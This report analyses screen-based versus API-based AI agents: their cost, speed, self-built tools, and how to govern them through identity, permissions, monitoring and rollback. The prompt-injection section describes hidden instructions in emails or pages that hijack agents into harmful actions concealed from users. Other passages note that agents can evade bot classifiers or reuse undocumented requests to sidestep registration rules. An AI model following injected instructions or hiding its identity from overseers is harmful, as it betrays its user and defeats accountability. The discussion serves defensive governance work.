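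The researchers then removed nearly all of that waiting. A click now produced a new screenshot in about 28 milliseconds, and the time taken by the computer fell from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3. But the average task took longer overall, at 99.0 seconds, and its cost rose from $0.53 to $0.91. Screenshots often arrived before the program had reacted. After opening a "Save As" window, for example, the agent got a screenshot that didn't show the window and had to request another almost six seconds later. A faster computer probably won't help much until models learn how long to wait.

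### The 45-fold gap

The largest gap comes from a 2026 test by the company Reflex, *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs*. Two agents running Claude Sonnet worked on the same admin panel for a small imitation shop. They had to find the customer named Smith with the most orders, accept all of that customer's pending reviews, and mark the most recent pending order as delivered. One agent worked from screenshots, while the other called the functions that the panel's buttons trigger.

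The API agent succeeded in eight calls. The screen agent accepted one of the four pending reviews and moved on, because it never scrolled down the page to the other three. The testers then wrote it a 14-step walkthrough that named the menus, tabs and fields to use, and it succeeded.

| | Screen, with walkthrough | API |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 3 | 5 |
| Steps | 53 | 8 |
| Input tokens | 550,976 | 12,151 |
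| Output tokens | 37,962 | 934 |
| Time | About 17 minutes | 20 seconds |

The "45x" is a ratio of input tokens. The screen agent took 6.6 times as many steps and read 6.8 times as many tokens per step, which multiplies to about 45. It also produced 41 times as many output tokens. Reflex gives no costs in dollars, but without discounts for repeated input, the cost ratio would be between 41 and 45.

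One task can't establish a general ratio, and Reflex has a commercial interest in a large one. It makes software for building web applications, and its own plugin automatically generated the API used in the test. Reflex published the code and data. The walkthrough makes the result harder to interpret because it helped only the screen agent, while the token count leaves out the work of writing it. The screen agent's usage also varied from 407,000 to 751,000 input tokens per run, so an average of three runs isn't very precise.

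Aggarwal and colleagues found that agents scoring between 88% and 92% on the same OSWorld tasks averaged anywhere from 6 to 37 rounds of action, where a round is one or more actions sent together. This contradicts the company's argument that the interface sets the number of steps, so better models will make each step cheaper but can't reduce the number. The count also varied between attempts by the same model. When GPT-6 Astra had to tidy a spreadsheet column of film titles, it entered formulas for successive rows on one attempt and needed seven rounds. On another, it selected the whole column, entered a single formula and finished in two.

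### Smaller gaps in broader tests

On the 729 business tasks that Bechard and colleagues tested, working through the browser cost between 2.3 and 7.7 times as much as working from a terminal, depending on the model. Web agents used 21 times as many tokens as terminal agents to find a particular page on ServiceNow, but only about twice as many for GitLab's social features. Terminal agents used more tokens only when sorting lists, apparently because they kept querying the list again to check its order. The web agents read accessibility trees as well as screenshots, so these ratios don't isolate the cost of images.

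An API can lose its cost advantage if the agent has to read documentation. That is why browsing was so much cheaper in the 2024 test by Song and colleagues, even though it took more steps. The API agent cost the least on the forum, which had the shortest documentation. Newer models often know a common API already or can work it out by trying requests. When Bechard and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6's terminal agent the platforms' documentation, its cost rose from $0.56 to $0.76 per task and its success rate didn't improve.

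Giving an agent several ways to read the web can be expensive too. In *WEB$HELL*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an agent that could read web pages as plain text or as accessibility trees. It succeeded on 74% of a sample of web navigation tasks, compared with an average of about 55% for ordinary browser agents, but it cost twice as much. It often read the same page in both formats to check that neither had left anything out.

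Kim and colleagues' alternative runs on the agent's side, so the website's owner doesn't have to build anything. It uses fixed rules, with no extra model calls, to convert each page into labelled pieces of text, tables and available actions, and stores the results so that the agent can search them instead of rereading the page. On six benchmarks, they got the highest scores with this method, at a cost similar to or lower than that of the other methods. An agent can therefore get part of the saving that people associate with APIs without using one. The method depends on a page's underlying code, so it doesn't help with desktop programs.

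### How fast screen agents are now

Screen agents are much faster than they were in 2025. The table shows some results from Aggarwal and colleagues. The scores include partial credit, and the times and costs are averages per task.

| Model and reasoning setting | Original OSWorld | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8%, 90 s, $0.53 | 68.2%, 904 s, $6.34 |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest | 91.6%, 127 s, $0.71 | 76.9%, 1,237 s, $8.18 |
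| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6%, 86 s, $0.39 | 52.1%, 1,386 s, $10.01 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6%, 127 s, $0.11 | 35.3%, 1,387 s, $1.88 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 91.6%, 250 s, $0.22 | 59.9%, 2,052 s, $2.92 |

The published median time for people on the original tasks is 112 seconds, so the fastest agents now work at about human speed on short tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra spends 14 to 21 minutes on tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, though it leaves many incomplete.

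Sending several actions at once (batching) accounts for some of the speed. When GPT-6 Astra had to take a new screenshot after every action, its score stayed at 91.6% but its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. Batching doesn't always help. It made Kimi K3, an open-weight model, slower and slightly less accurate at one reasoning setting, but much faster at another.

Reducing reasoning doesn't always save money either. On its low reasoning setting, the older Gemini 3 Flash Preview cost $1.40 per task and scored 33.6%. On medium, it cost $0.59, scored 57.6%, and took a little over half as long. On low, it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text with key combinations.

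APIs are still faster, but only modestly outside the admin-panel test. On the business platforms, terminal agents took roughly half to nine-tenths as long as web agents. In the desktop comparison by Zhou and colleagues, prepared commands cut the time by 15% to 44%.

### Is cost a kind of capability?

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same success rate on the business tasks through the browser (72.2%) as from a terminal (72.7%), but an attempt cost $3.29 through the browser and $0.56 from the terminal. With a budget of $1,000, the number of completed tasks would be

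- 1,000 / 3.29 × 0.722 ≈ 219 through the browser
- 1,000 / 0.56 × 0.727 ≈ 1,298 from the terminal

If a company has thousands of tasks and only $1,000 to spend, the terminal agent can complete about six times as many as the browser agent. A company with only 200 tasks would pay $658 for the browser or $112 for the terminal and get about the same number done. Using an API saves the second company money but doesn't make its agent more capable in any useful sense.

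Cost also determines which tasks are worth handing to an agent. Counting failed attempts, each completed task costs about $4.56 through the browser and $0.77 from the terminal, so the API makes it worthwhile to hand over tasks worth between those two amounts. None of these studies measures how many real tasks fall in that range, so they don't show how much capability the lower cost adds.

Changing the model can matter more than changing the interface. GPT-5.4 completed 73.4% of the same tasks through the browser at $0.43 per attempt, so $1,000 would buy about 1,700 completed tasks, more than Sonnet 4.6 would complete from a terminal for the same money. A company using Sonnet through the browser could save more by changing models than by building an API for its agent, and could save even more by doing both.

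The cost of human checking also narrows the gap. If an employee paid $30 an hour spends two minutes checking each result, every attempt costs a dollar more. The browser then costs $4.29, less than three times the terminal's $1.56.

### What falling prices change

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, costs fall by a factor of *r* in ln *r* / ln 13 years. Sonnet 4.6's roughly sixfold cost gap is therefore equivalent to about eight months of falling prices, and a 45-fold gap to about a year and a half.

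This estimate isn't specific to computer use, but the cost of operating a screen has also fallen quickly. In June 2026, the best run in the OSWorld 2.0 paper earned 54.8% of the available credit at about $72 per task. By September, Gemini 3.8 Flash earned 59.9% for under $3 per task. The two tests used different sets of tasks and software around the model, so the true decline may be smaller or larger than these figures suggest.

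Falling prices don't close the gap by themselves, since a cheaper model makes the API cheaper as well. If both of Sonnet 4.6's costs fell 13-fold a year, they would develop like this:

| | Browser | Terminal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $3.29 | $0.56 | $2.73 |
| After one year | $0.25 | $0.04 | $0.21 |
| After two years | $0.02 | $0.003 | $0.02 |

The ratio stays at about six throughout, but by the end few people would care about the difference on a single task. The ratio could also change, because screen agents may learn to do more in each round and API agents may get better tools, like the single general one that cut Sonnet 4.6's cost to $0.15 per task.

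Cheaper models also weaken the financial case for building an API. A $5,000 integration that saves $2.73 per attempt would pay for itself after about 1,830 attempts, but one that saves 21 cents would take about 23,800. But APIs are also getting cheaper to build. Reflex argues that an API costs almost nothing when a plugin generates it from the application's existing code. That works only for software a company controls, and Reflex recommends screen agents for software it doesn't.

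The ratio will continue to matter for some uses. A company that runs a million tasks at the prices in the table's second row would pay about $253,000 through the browser and $43,000 from the terminal. Small amounts can also matter when margins are thin. An online seller who makes 10 cents on each order could afford to have the terminal agent process it after one year but couldn't afford the browser agent until the second year.

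Delay is the main obstacle in real-time work, and a cheaper model isn't necessarily faster. On the original OSWorld tasks, with both models on their low settings, Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra but took 127 seconds, compared with Astra's 90. GPT-6 Astra spent about 13 seconds on each round of actions. That is fine for filing an expense claim overnight, but too slow for a price that changes every second and awkward when a customer is waiting on the phone. In the admin-panel test, Claude Haiku, a smaller model, finished the whole job through the API in under eight seconds.

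Working from images doesn't have to be that slow. Aggarwal and Welleck trained a 9-billion-parameter model to control two simulated robot arms by writing its actions as text, much as a computer-use agent does. It received a new camera image every second and took about 400 milliseconds to write an action. But they trained it on only two tasks, and it succeeded in 56% of attempts, so it is far from an agent that could operate unfamiliar software at that speed.

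## What can an agent do only through an interface built for software?

Most tests of success and cost use tasks that an agent can do on a screen, so they can't measure what an agent misses when there is no screen. Some useful work has no screen, though less than one might expect, and agents can write many of the missing interfaces themselves. But they can't give themselves permissions that their accounts lack or make others agree to deal with them.

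### Work that has no screen

An agent can get large amounts of data out of Google's Search Console without an API, although people often assume that moving data in bulk requires one. Search Console tells website owners how their pages do in search results. According to Google's *A deep dive into Search Console performance data filtering and limits* (2022), an owner can export at most 1,000 rows through the screen, but up to 50,000 rows a day for each site and type of search through the API. Collecting as much through the screen would take an agent at least 50 exports, with different filters each time so that the rows didn't repeat, which is slow but possible in principle. A better option is the daily transfer announced in Google's *Bulk data export* (2023), which an agent could set up by clicking in Search Console. Google would then send nearly all the data each day, with no daily row limit.

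Continuous monitoring is also mainly a problem of speed and cost. GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, can notify a registered program when there is new code to test, according to its *Using the REST API to interact with checks*. An agent using the screen has to keep looking at the page. If it looks once a minute, it learns of a change 30 seconds late on average and takes 1,440 screenshots a day, which use about 2.9 million tokens at 2,000 tokens each. An ordinary script could watch the page instead and call the model only when something changed, though it might still miss a message that appeared and vanished between looks.

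Some functions are available only to software. A check run on GitHub is a report attached to a particular version of some code, for instance on whether its tests passed. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for check runs*, only a GitHub App, a program registered with the site, can create one, while logged-in people can only view them. An agent with only a person's login therefore can't create a check run, however well it uses the website. But this is a rule GitHub chose, and the agent's user can register an app on the website and let the agent send the requests from a terminal.

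When agents deal with each other, there may be no screen, because no person takes part. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Garcia and Hahn, 2026) describes one such purchase. An agent asks a server for a package of instructions. The server replies with the web's "payment required" code, the amount, the currency and where to pay. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request with proof, and the server checks the proof and sends the package. The price can be as low as half a cent, far less than it would cost an agent to click through a checkout page. If the server accepts payment only this way, an agent that can act only through a screen can't buy the package.

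Negotiation is less of a problem, since two agents can bargain by email. Chan and colleagues describe a faster method in which agents first agree in ordinary language on a structured format, then exchange data in it. For enforceable commitments, they suggest smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that make a payment when agreed conditions hold. The other side can read the program before relying on it. Smart contracts work the same way for people, so agents don't need a special version. The main obstacle is getting reliable digital information about the physical world, such as the condition of a building, when a contract depends on it.

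The exceptions therefore weaken the argument less than they seem to. An agent limited to a screen would lose some abilities, but one with a terminal could regain most of them through ordinary APIs. Only the payment exchange comes close to needing an interface made for agents, and any program with money to spend could use it.

### Work that has no API

Conversely, an agent can do some tasks only through an interface built for people. *ClawGUI* (2026), which describes a system for building phone agents, points out that many applications have no programmatic interface. Others have one that lacks particular functions, such as ServiceNow's, which had no way to temporarily act as another user. Some tasks also require looking at images, such as finding the most expensive boat photographed on the water.

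A website that seems to have no API may have an undocumented one. When someone clicks a button on a web page, the page usually sends a request to the company's server, and another program can often send the same request. *APISENSOR* (2026) found working requests of this kind behind the management pages of Dify, an open-source platform for building AI applications. The official documentation omitted them or described them only indirectly, so an agent that relied on it might wrongly conclude that the functions had no API. Software built by Tham and colleagues found no internal APIs it could use on two of 20 new sites, so their claim that every modern website has them is too strong.

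### How an agent turns clicks into tools

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AXIS*, had agents explore Microsoft Word and turn what they learned into reusable tools, which the paper calls skills. A skill for inserting a table, for example, replaces three clicks with one call. AXIS makes skills as follows:

1. An agent practises on sample documents. In one mode it follows instructions from Word's help pages. In the other it makes up its own tasks, starting from half-edited documents and either going deeper into one menu or moving across to others.
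2. Another agent goes through the record of these actions and picks out stretches that accomplish something useful.
3. A third agent writes each stretch as code, with blanks in place of particular values such as the size of the table. The code may still click through the menus at this point.
4. A fourth agent consults Word's documentation and the existing skills, and replaces clicks with API calls.
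5. The system checks that the code has the right form and doesn't rely on functions that don't exist. It then runs the skill with various inputs and examines the resulting document.

In AXIS, later skills can call earlier ones. The system began with six basic actions and 347 sample documents and ended with 73 skills, 29 of which were built from other skills.

Lu and colleagues compared AXIS with UFO, a screen agent for Windows, on 50 Word tasks. AXIS cut the average time from 59.5 seconds to 29.9 and the average cost from $0.40 to $0.20, and it raised the success rate from 52% to 84%. However, AXIS was a hybrid that took 48 actions on the screen and 39 through APIs across these tasks.

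The paper's abstract gives a larger time saving of 65–70%, but that compares AXIS with people working by hand. In a separate study with volunteers, people took 167.6 seconds on the harder tasks and succeeded 97.5% of the time. AXIS took 57.1 seconds and succeeded 95% of the time, while UFO succeeded 45% of the time.

These experiments used GPT-4o, which was poor at operating screens, so the gap in success would probably be smaller now. AXIS and UFO also differ in more than their tools. AXIS practised on tasks from Word's help pages, and some of the 50 test tasks came from Microsoft's Word website, so the practice and test tasks may overlap. Most importantly, Microsoft had already given Word an extensive, well-documented API, and AXIS learned to write shortcuts to it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that AXIS offers limited support for programs that Python can't control.

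*WALT* (Prabhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tried something similar on websites, without API documentation. One agent demonstrates a feature of the site, another turns the demonstration into a tool, and a third tests it. Finding the cheapest blue kayak on a classified-ads site might take eight or more steps on the screen, but only one call to a search tool that accepts a phrase, a category and a sort order. Where possible, the tool skips the search form by putting these details directly in the page's address.

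On the classified-ads site, these tools raised GPT-5 mini's success rate from 57.5% to 61.5%, or about nine more of the 234 tasks, and cut the average number of steps from 8.9 to 6.5. Tools based on the researchers' own demonstrations raised the success rate to 66.0%. This test isolates the effect of the tools better than the one in Word, because the model and the rest of the system stayed the same. The four-point gain is close to what ready-made tools usually added to reasonably good screen agents. However, the agent has to explore each site in advance to build the tools, a redesign can break them, and CAPTCHAs can block the agent.

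### Wrapping whole programs in commands

*CLI-Anything* (Yang, Fan and Huang, 2026) describes a procedure for giving a whole desktop program typed commands. The builder, which can be a coding agent, finds the engine behind the program's graphical interface, works out which functions the buttons call, and writes commands that return structured text. The commands run the real program to produce the finished file. Tests then open that file, because a program can report success without producing anything. Each set of commands comes with instructions an agent can read, and a public catalogue listed 65 sets by June 2026.

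Blender was a fairly easy case because Python scripts can already control it. When an agent types a command to add a cube or a light, the new software updates a text description of the scene. It later converts the description into a Python script, which Blender runs without opening a window. The new software has 53 public commands.

Slay the Spire II, a card game, had no comparable interface, so one was added through a modification that runs inside the game. It reads the cards, enemies and available choices, and accepts 24 kinds of action, such as playing a card or ending a turn. For some actions it has to press the game's buttons in code, because part of the game's logic is tied to them. So even when a program has no API, someone who can modify it may be able to add one, but an agent can't do that to software on another company's server.

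Yang and colleagues accept that agents will still need the screen when a program's data is unreadable, when its functions can't be called from outside, or when only the picture shows whether something worked. They report the catalogue's size and use but don't compare success rates with screen agents. Zhou and colleagues did test commands from this project in their comparison, but the commands covered only 37.6% of the success checks until GPT-5.5 repaired them. The catalogue also includes contributed work, so its size doesn't show how much agents can build unaided.

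Other projects use similar methods. *CUA-Universe* (2026) provides about 404 commands for 16 applications. It uses a program's own commands where they are good enough and otherwise works on the project file or the running program. o3 wrote the code for many of the tools in OSWorld-MCP. Models can do much of this programming, although researchers chose the programs and designed the process here.

### Mixing routes on a phone

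A phone agent that can write or borrow tools still has to choose when to use them. *PhoneHarness* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Android phones in which a planning model can type commands, call tools for tasks such as email and web search, or hand a limited job to a model that operates the screen. The planner is instructed to prefer commands and tools when they are reliable. The researchers supplied the tools, so the experiment tests agents' ability to combine these routes rather than their ability to build tools.

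The table compares Seed2.0-Pro working directly on the phone with the same model filling both roles in PhoneHarness.

| Type of task | Tasks | Model alone | With PhoneHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone settings, files and similar jobs | 30 | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| One app, mainly on the screen | 30 | 76.7% | 63.3% |
| Work assisted by tools | 35 | 28.6% | 74.3% |
| Several apps | 29 | 65.5% | 65.5% |
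| All | 124 | 62.1% | 75.0% |

PhoneHarness completed 16 more tasks overall. It completed four more phone settings and file tasks but four fewer single-app tasks, so the net gain came entirely from tool-assisted tasks. Li and colleagues put a task in that group if its expected solution included commands or tools, so the size of the overall gain depends heavily on how many such tasks they chose. PhoneHarness may have done worse on single-app tasks because its planner has to describe the job to a separate model that does the clicking.

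The mixed system was also a little faster, averaging 155 seconds on a separate set of tasks, compared with 202 for an agent that used only the screen. This supports the modest claim that tools help a lot with sending an email or producing a document but can get in the way when the agent has to find something in an app.

### An API's speed without the provider's conditions

If agents can make good tools for themselves, dedicated infrastructure may add little capability even where clicking is slow. Testing this would mean comparing an agent that has a screen and its own tools with the same agent when it also has the provider's tools. None of these experiments makes that comparison. They show that AI systems can produce working tools, and that such tools can save steps and time. The claim that strong agents could do without official tools on long, difficult jobs is still an inference.

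Self-built tools also affect the argument about governance. Google's calendar server rejects applications that haven't registered as AI agents, but an agent that reuses the requests behind a web page may never encounter such a rule. Tham and colleagues describe Unbrowse, a product that works this way. It records the requests a site's pages send while an agent browses, works out how to repeat them, and shares the instructions with other agents. Each agent then sends the requests itself, using its own user's login.

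Saved requests are faster than driving a browser, at least for looking things up. Across 94 websites, they took an average of 0.95 seconds, compared with 3.4 seconds for a script driving a browser. Working out the requests on a new site took 12.4 seconds on average, so reusing them makes up the extra time after about (12.4 − 3.4) / (3.4 − 0.95) ≈ 4 uses. One of the three authors works for Unbrowse. The test measured the third run on each site, after two warm-up runs. The browser script didn't have to wait for a model to decide where to click, so the time saved over a screen agent could be larger.

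Tham and colleagues say that using sites that haven't opted in is a legal "grey area". Their software doesn't yet check robots.txt, the file where site owners list what automated visitors should not access. Sharing instructions also creates a new danger, because someone could publish instructions that send other users' requests to a fraudulent address.

Website owners still have some control. Unbrowse doesn't get around logins, and its median speed advantage was only 2.1-fold on heavily protected sites, compared with 6.8-fold on unprotected ones. Sites that block everything except browsers would stop it completely. But these defences work against automated traffic in general, and owners can't use them to identify which agent sent a request or who is responsible for it. None of these studies measured how often owners could identify either, so the claim that self-built tools make agents harder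 to identify is only a reasonable guess.

When an agent uses software on the user's own computer, the provider may not see its actions at all, and *ClawGUI* warns that users can't easily watch or interrupt an agent that works through commands. Some self-built tools, such as those Yang and colleagues describe, partly make up for this because they can record changes and undo them. Without outside limits, safety depends largely on the model's own refusals. In PhoneHarness's safety tests, different pairs of models refused between 80% and 90% of dangerous actions.

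Self-built tools also strengthen the response to the overhang worry, because an agent that can already log in to a payroll system may be able to write the tool its company declined to build. An agent without a login can write the code, but the code won't work.

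## Do interfaces built for agents make them easier to govern?

An interface built for agents can make them much easier to govern, but only if its developer adds ways to identify agents, limit them and record what they do. Many developers haven't done this, and some public agent interfaces don't even require a login, which leaves people with less control than an ordinary website would. Support for these benefits is also mostly argument, because researchers have measured the weaknesses of existing agent interfaces far more often than the advantages of good ones.

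### One record change by both routes

Suppose a supplier emails a company to say its bank account has changed, and an accounts clerk asks an agent to update the supplier's record.

When the agent works through the screen, it opens the accounting program under the clerk's login, finds the supplier and types the new account number. The program's log attributes the change to the clerk. The agent could also have paid invoices or deleted suppliers, because the clerk's login allows both. The clerk can watch the agent work and close the window if something looks wrong. If the agent changes the wrong supplier, the clerk can retype the old number, provided someone kept a record of it.

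With a well-built agent interface, the agent uses its own credential to send one request to a tool such as `update_supplier`. The log lists both the agent and the clerk. The credential covers supplier records but not payments, and a second employee must approve any change of bank details before it takes effect. An administrator can cancel the credential without locking the clerk out.

None of this comes automatically with the tool. A developer could offer the same `update_supplier` tool to anyone with a shared key that gives access to the whole system. That would give the agent faster access without giving anyone more control over it.

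| | Screen, under the clerk's login | Tool with a shared key | Tool with identity and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The clerk, according to the log | Anyone with the key | This agent, for this clerk |
| Permissions | Everything the clerk can do | Everything the key opens | Supplier records only |
| Record | The program's log, plus any screenshots the agent's application keeps | Whatever the developer chose to log | Each request, with the agent and the user |
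| Stopping | Close the window or lock the clerk's account | Cancel the key for everyone | Cancel this agent's credential |
| Undoing | Whatever the program offers people | Whatever the developer built | Whatever the developer built |

### Knowing who acted

When an agent uses a person's login, the service can tell which account made a change but often not whether the person or the agent made it. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, argue that this makes auditing impossible. That is too strong if the service only needs somebody to hold responsible. As Chan and colleagues point out, a login already ties the agent's actions to its user. The missing information matters more to a company that wants to know whether a clerk or the agent made a mistake, especially if fifty other clerks use the same agent.

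Websites can recognise some agents by the way they use a page. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven browsing agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum on a purpose-built website. The agents' pointers jumped straight to each target instead of moving across the page as people's did. A classifier trained on such habits and on technical details of each visitor's browser could distinguish all seven agents from people and from one another. When tested on a kind of task that wasn't in its training data, it still scored at least 0.93 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

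Existing defences did much worse. Free controls from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself. But the classifier recognises only the products in its training data, and a developer could make an agent's pointer move more like a person's to avoid detection. Even when the classifier works, it identifies the product but not the particular copy or the person using it.

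Signed requests identify agents more dependably. The agent's developer publishes a cryptographic key, the agent attaches a signature to each web request, and the website checks the signature against the key. This works on ordinary web pages, so a screen agent can identify itself without a separate interface. But *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a review of public information about 30 agents, found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven agents published stable browser labels and internet addresses that websites could check, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. For 21 of the 30, the review found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI.

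*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a valid signature also doesn't prove to a website that an AI model had any part in the request, because an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity.

API credentials have a different limitation, because each one usually works with a single service. If an agent causes trouble on three websites, or creates helper agents to do parts of a job, separate credentials don't show that the incidents have the same origin. The agent IDs that Chan and colleagues propose could show this if services recognised them, which would be an improvement over both screen-based access and today's APIs.

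### Granting narrow permissions

Zhang and colleagues argue that APIs allow tighter limits on agents than screens do. A developer can give each kind of request its own login check, permissions and rate limit, whereas an agent using a screen may accidentally reach a button that deletes something. They give reasons for this but no measurements.

Wibowo and Polyzos describe how narrow permissions could work. Let *U* be the set of things the user may do, *A* the set of things the agent's registration allows, and *C* the set of things the current session allows. The agent may then do only what is in all three sets:

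allowed actions = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *C*

Suppose a clerk may edit supplier records, pay invoices and delete records. The agent's registration allows it only to edit supplier records, and its current session is limited to one supplier. The agent can therefore edit that supplier's record and do nothing else, even if somebody tricks it into trying. An agent that borrows the clerk's login can do everything the clerk can do.

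A company can get part of this protection without any agent interface. It can give the agent its own account in the accounting program, with access only to supplier records, and let the agent use the screen. The log will then list the agent's account, and an administrator can disable it. This won't work on most shopping sites, which have only one kind of customer account, and a business program may not offer a role narrow enough. Where it does work, the control comes from the agent's identity and permissions.

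Agent interfaces often grant far more access than a task needs. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), GitHub's official MCP server offers more than 90 tools. Some, such as `get_pull_requests`, only read information, but others can delete files or the logs of automated jobs. Most applications that connect to MCP servers give users no easy way to switch off the dangerous tools. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of an email-summarising tool that can also send and delete emails. Permissions tend to build up as developers add features, because nobody removes the old ones.

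It is harder to say how common excessive permissions are. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, analysed the code of 2,562 MCP applications and found that 1,438 used network functions and 1,237 used system resources. Those counts show how much access the applications have, but not how much of it is excessive. A tool that fetches web pages, for example, needs network access.

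### Hidden instructions

Narrow permissions matter partly because outsiders can sometimes take control of an agent. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email or web page, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. The supplier's email about a new bank account might contain such instructions.

Chan and colleagues argue that interfaces designed for agents would leave fewer places to hide prompt injections. A web page can contain changes that people can't see, while an API returns only the data the agent asked for. They acknowledge that this data could still contain an injection.

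The best large test doesn't clearly support their argument. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models. An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and didn't reveal it in its final answer to the user.

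| | Agents using tools | Agents using a screen |
|---|---|---|
| All models tested | 4.82% | 3.13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.9% | 16.2% |

Attacks on tool-using agents succeeded more often overall, but both of the individual models in the table were more vulnerable when using a computer. (Dziemian and colleagues write that Opus 4.5 was the only exception, but their figures show that Gemini was one too.) Three of the models couldn't process images, so they count only towards the first column. The competition also used different tasks for each interface, with 18 scenarios for tool use and eight for computer use, so it can't show which is safer for the same job. All these models are now several releases old.

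The places where attackers could put their text suggest a more limited version of the argument. In the screen scenarios, these included advertisements and sidebars, which a tool that returns only a booking record would leave out. In the tool scenarios, they included messages and reviews, which an agent often has to read to do its work. An agent interface can remove the text around the content an agent needs, but it can't stop attackers from putting instructions in a supplier's email or other content the agent has to read.

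An attacker can keep trying, so a low success rate per attempt can still add up to a high chance of success. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Participants succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios against Opus 4.5, the most resistant model. They had more information than most real attackers, though, since they could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

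A company should therefore expect some injections to work and should limit the damage they can do. If a second employee has to confirm new bank details by phoning the supplier, a hijacked agent can't redirect a payment alone. The accounting program could enforce that rule for clicks as well as tool calls, but many programs were designed to assume that a trusted person was clicking.

### Recording, watching and stopping

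Agents that use the screen are easier to supervise while they work. Zhang and colleagues note that users can watch each click and keystroke as it happens and step in. API calls usually run in the background, and the user sees only the result.

Watching an agent is of little use to someone who can't interrupt it. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use's agent both worked on visible web pages but gave users no easy way to intervene before the agent finished. Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them, and four had none despite running on their own. Five offered a "watch mode" for following critical actions live. The reviewers relied on documentation and didn't test whether these controls worked.

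Watching an agent also takes time, which the user hoped to save. Chan and colleagues discuss oversight layers, systems that monitor an agent and call in a person or another program when an action looks risky. A company can put one around a screen agent or an API agent. An oversight layer is easier to build for tool calls, because a call to `update_supplier` with a new account number plainly changes bank details, while the coordinates of a left click don't show what the click will do. People may still approve requests without reading them if the system asks too often.

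Tool calls are also easier to review afterwards. Chan and colleagues think it is probably infeasible to link individual mouse clicks to agents, and they ask whether linking groups of actions would be better. A tool call already groups actions, since it replaces a series of clicks with one named operation and its inputs. The agent's own application can save screenshots and clicks, but the accounting company normally can't see them, and only 10 of the 30 agents in the index provided detailed traces of their actions.

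*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes identity and logging as foundational controls because other controls depend on them. To stop an agent that changed a supplier's record, an administrator has to know which agent it was. If the agent used a clerk's login, the safest response is to lock the clerk's account, which also stops the clerk from working. Giving the agent a separate credential lets the administrator stop it without locking out the clerk.

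### Undoing what an agent did

The case for agent interfaces is weakest when it comes to undoing an agent's actions. Ordinary websites already let people cancel orders, return goods and restore old versions of documents, and banks can reverse fraudulent payments. A screen agent, or a person correcting its mistakes, can use all of these. An agent interface could add a single request that reverses everything an agent did in the past hour, but somebody would have to build it, and the service would need a record of which changes the agent made.

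Chan and colleagues give several reasons why companies might not build such rollbacks. A shop can't predict its sales if buyers' agents can reverse any order. Users might also supervise their agents less carefully if they knew somebody else would pay for the mistakes, although insurance with a deductible could reduce that problem. Some actions can't be undone. The clerk can restore the supplier's old account number in seconds, but that won't recover money the company has already paid to a thief.

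None of these sources measures whether people can reverse an agent's actions more often, or faster, when it uses a dedicated interface.

### What a separate channel would add

So far the comparison has concerned one agent and one company. Chan and colleagues make a broader case for agent channels, which keep all agent traffic to a service separate from human traffic. A channel could be a separate software interface or a reserved block of internet addresses. Guest Wi-Fi similarly keeps unfamiliar devices off the rest of a home or office network.

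A service with an interface built for agents could count what agents do there, which might help economists as well as security staff. It could apply rules that would annoy human users, such as a delay before large payments take effect or special handling of sensitive data. It could also require an ID from every visitor, which is difficult on an interface that agents share with older programs, because those programs have no agent IDs. Any ordinary programs that used the agent interface would have to follow its rules too.

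The most distinctive benefit of a separate agent interface is that a service could close it in an emergency, such as a harmful message spreading from agent to agent, and leave the human interface open. Without a separate interface, the service would have to shut everyone out or try to identify the agents one by one. The benefit depends on how many agents use the agent interface, since closing it doesn't stop agents that use the human one.

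A website could also sort its visitors by behaviour and send suspected agents to a more restricted version of the site. Chan and colleagues say that this would amount to an agent channel without a new interface. Wang and colleagues' study suggests that this sorting is feasible for now. But their classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its best accuracy, and an agent could change a bank account number in less time.

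The case for agent channels is plausible, but it rests entirely on argument. None of these studies measured how quickly a service's staff could contain an incident with and without a channel.

### Agent interfaces with fewer limits than a website

Some agent interfaces lack protections that people take for granted on a website. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 working MCP servers on the public internet. About 41% let anyone use their tools without logging in, and 29% relied on a fixed key or token. Only 30% used OAuth, a standard way for users to grant an application access to their accounts.

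Most of the open servers the researchers looked at were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them. But one, which a company had meant for internal use, let anyone who connected search more than 5,000 records with customers' names, phone numbers and addresses. An agent using the screen of a normal customer-records program would at least have needed a password.

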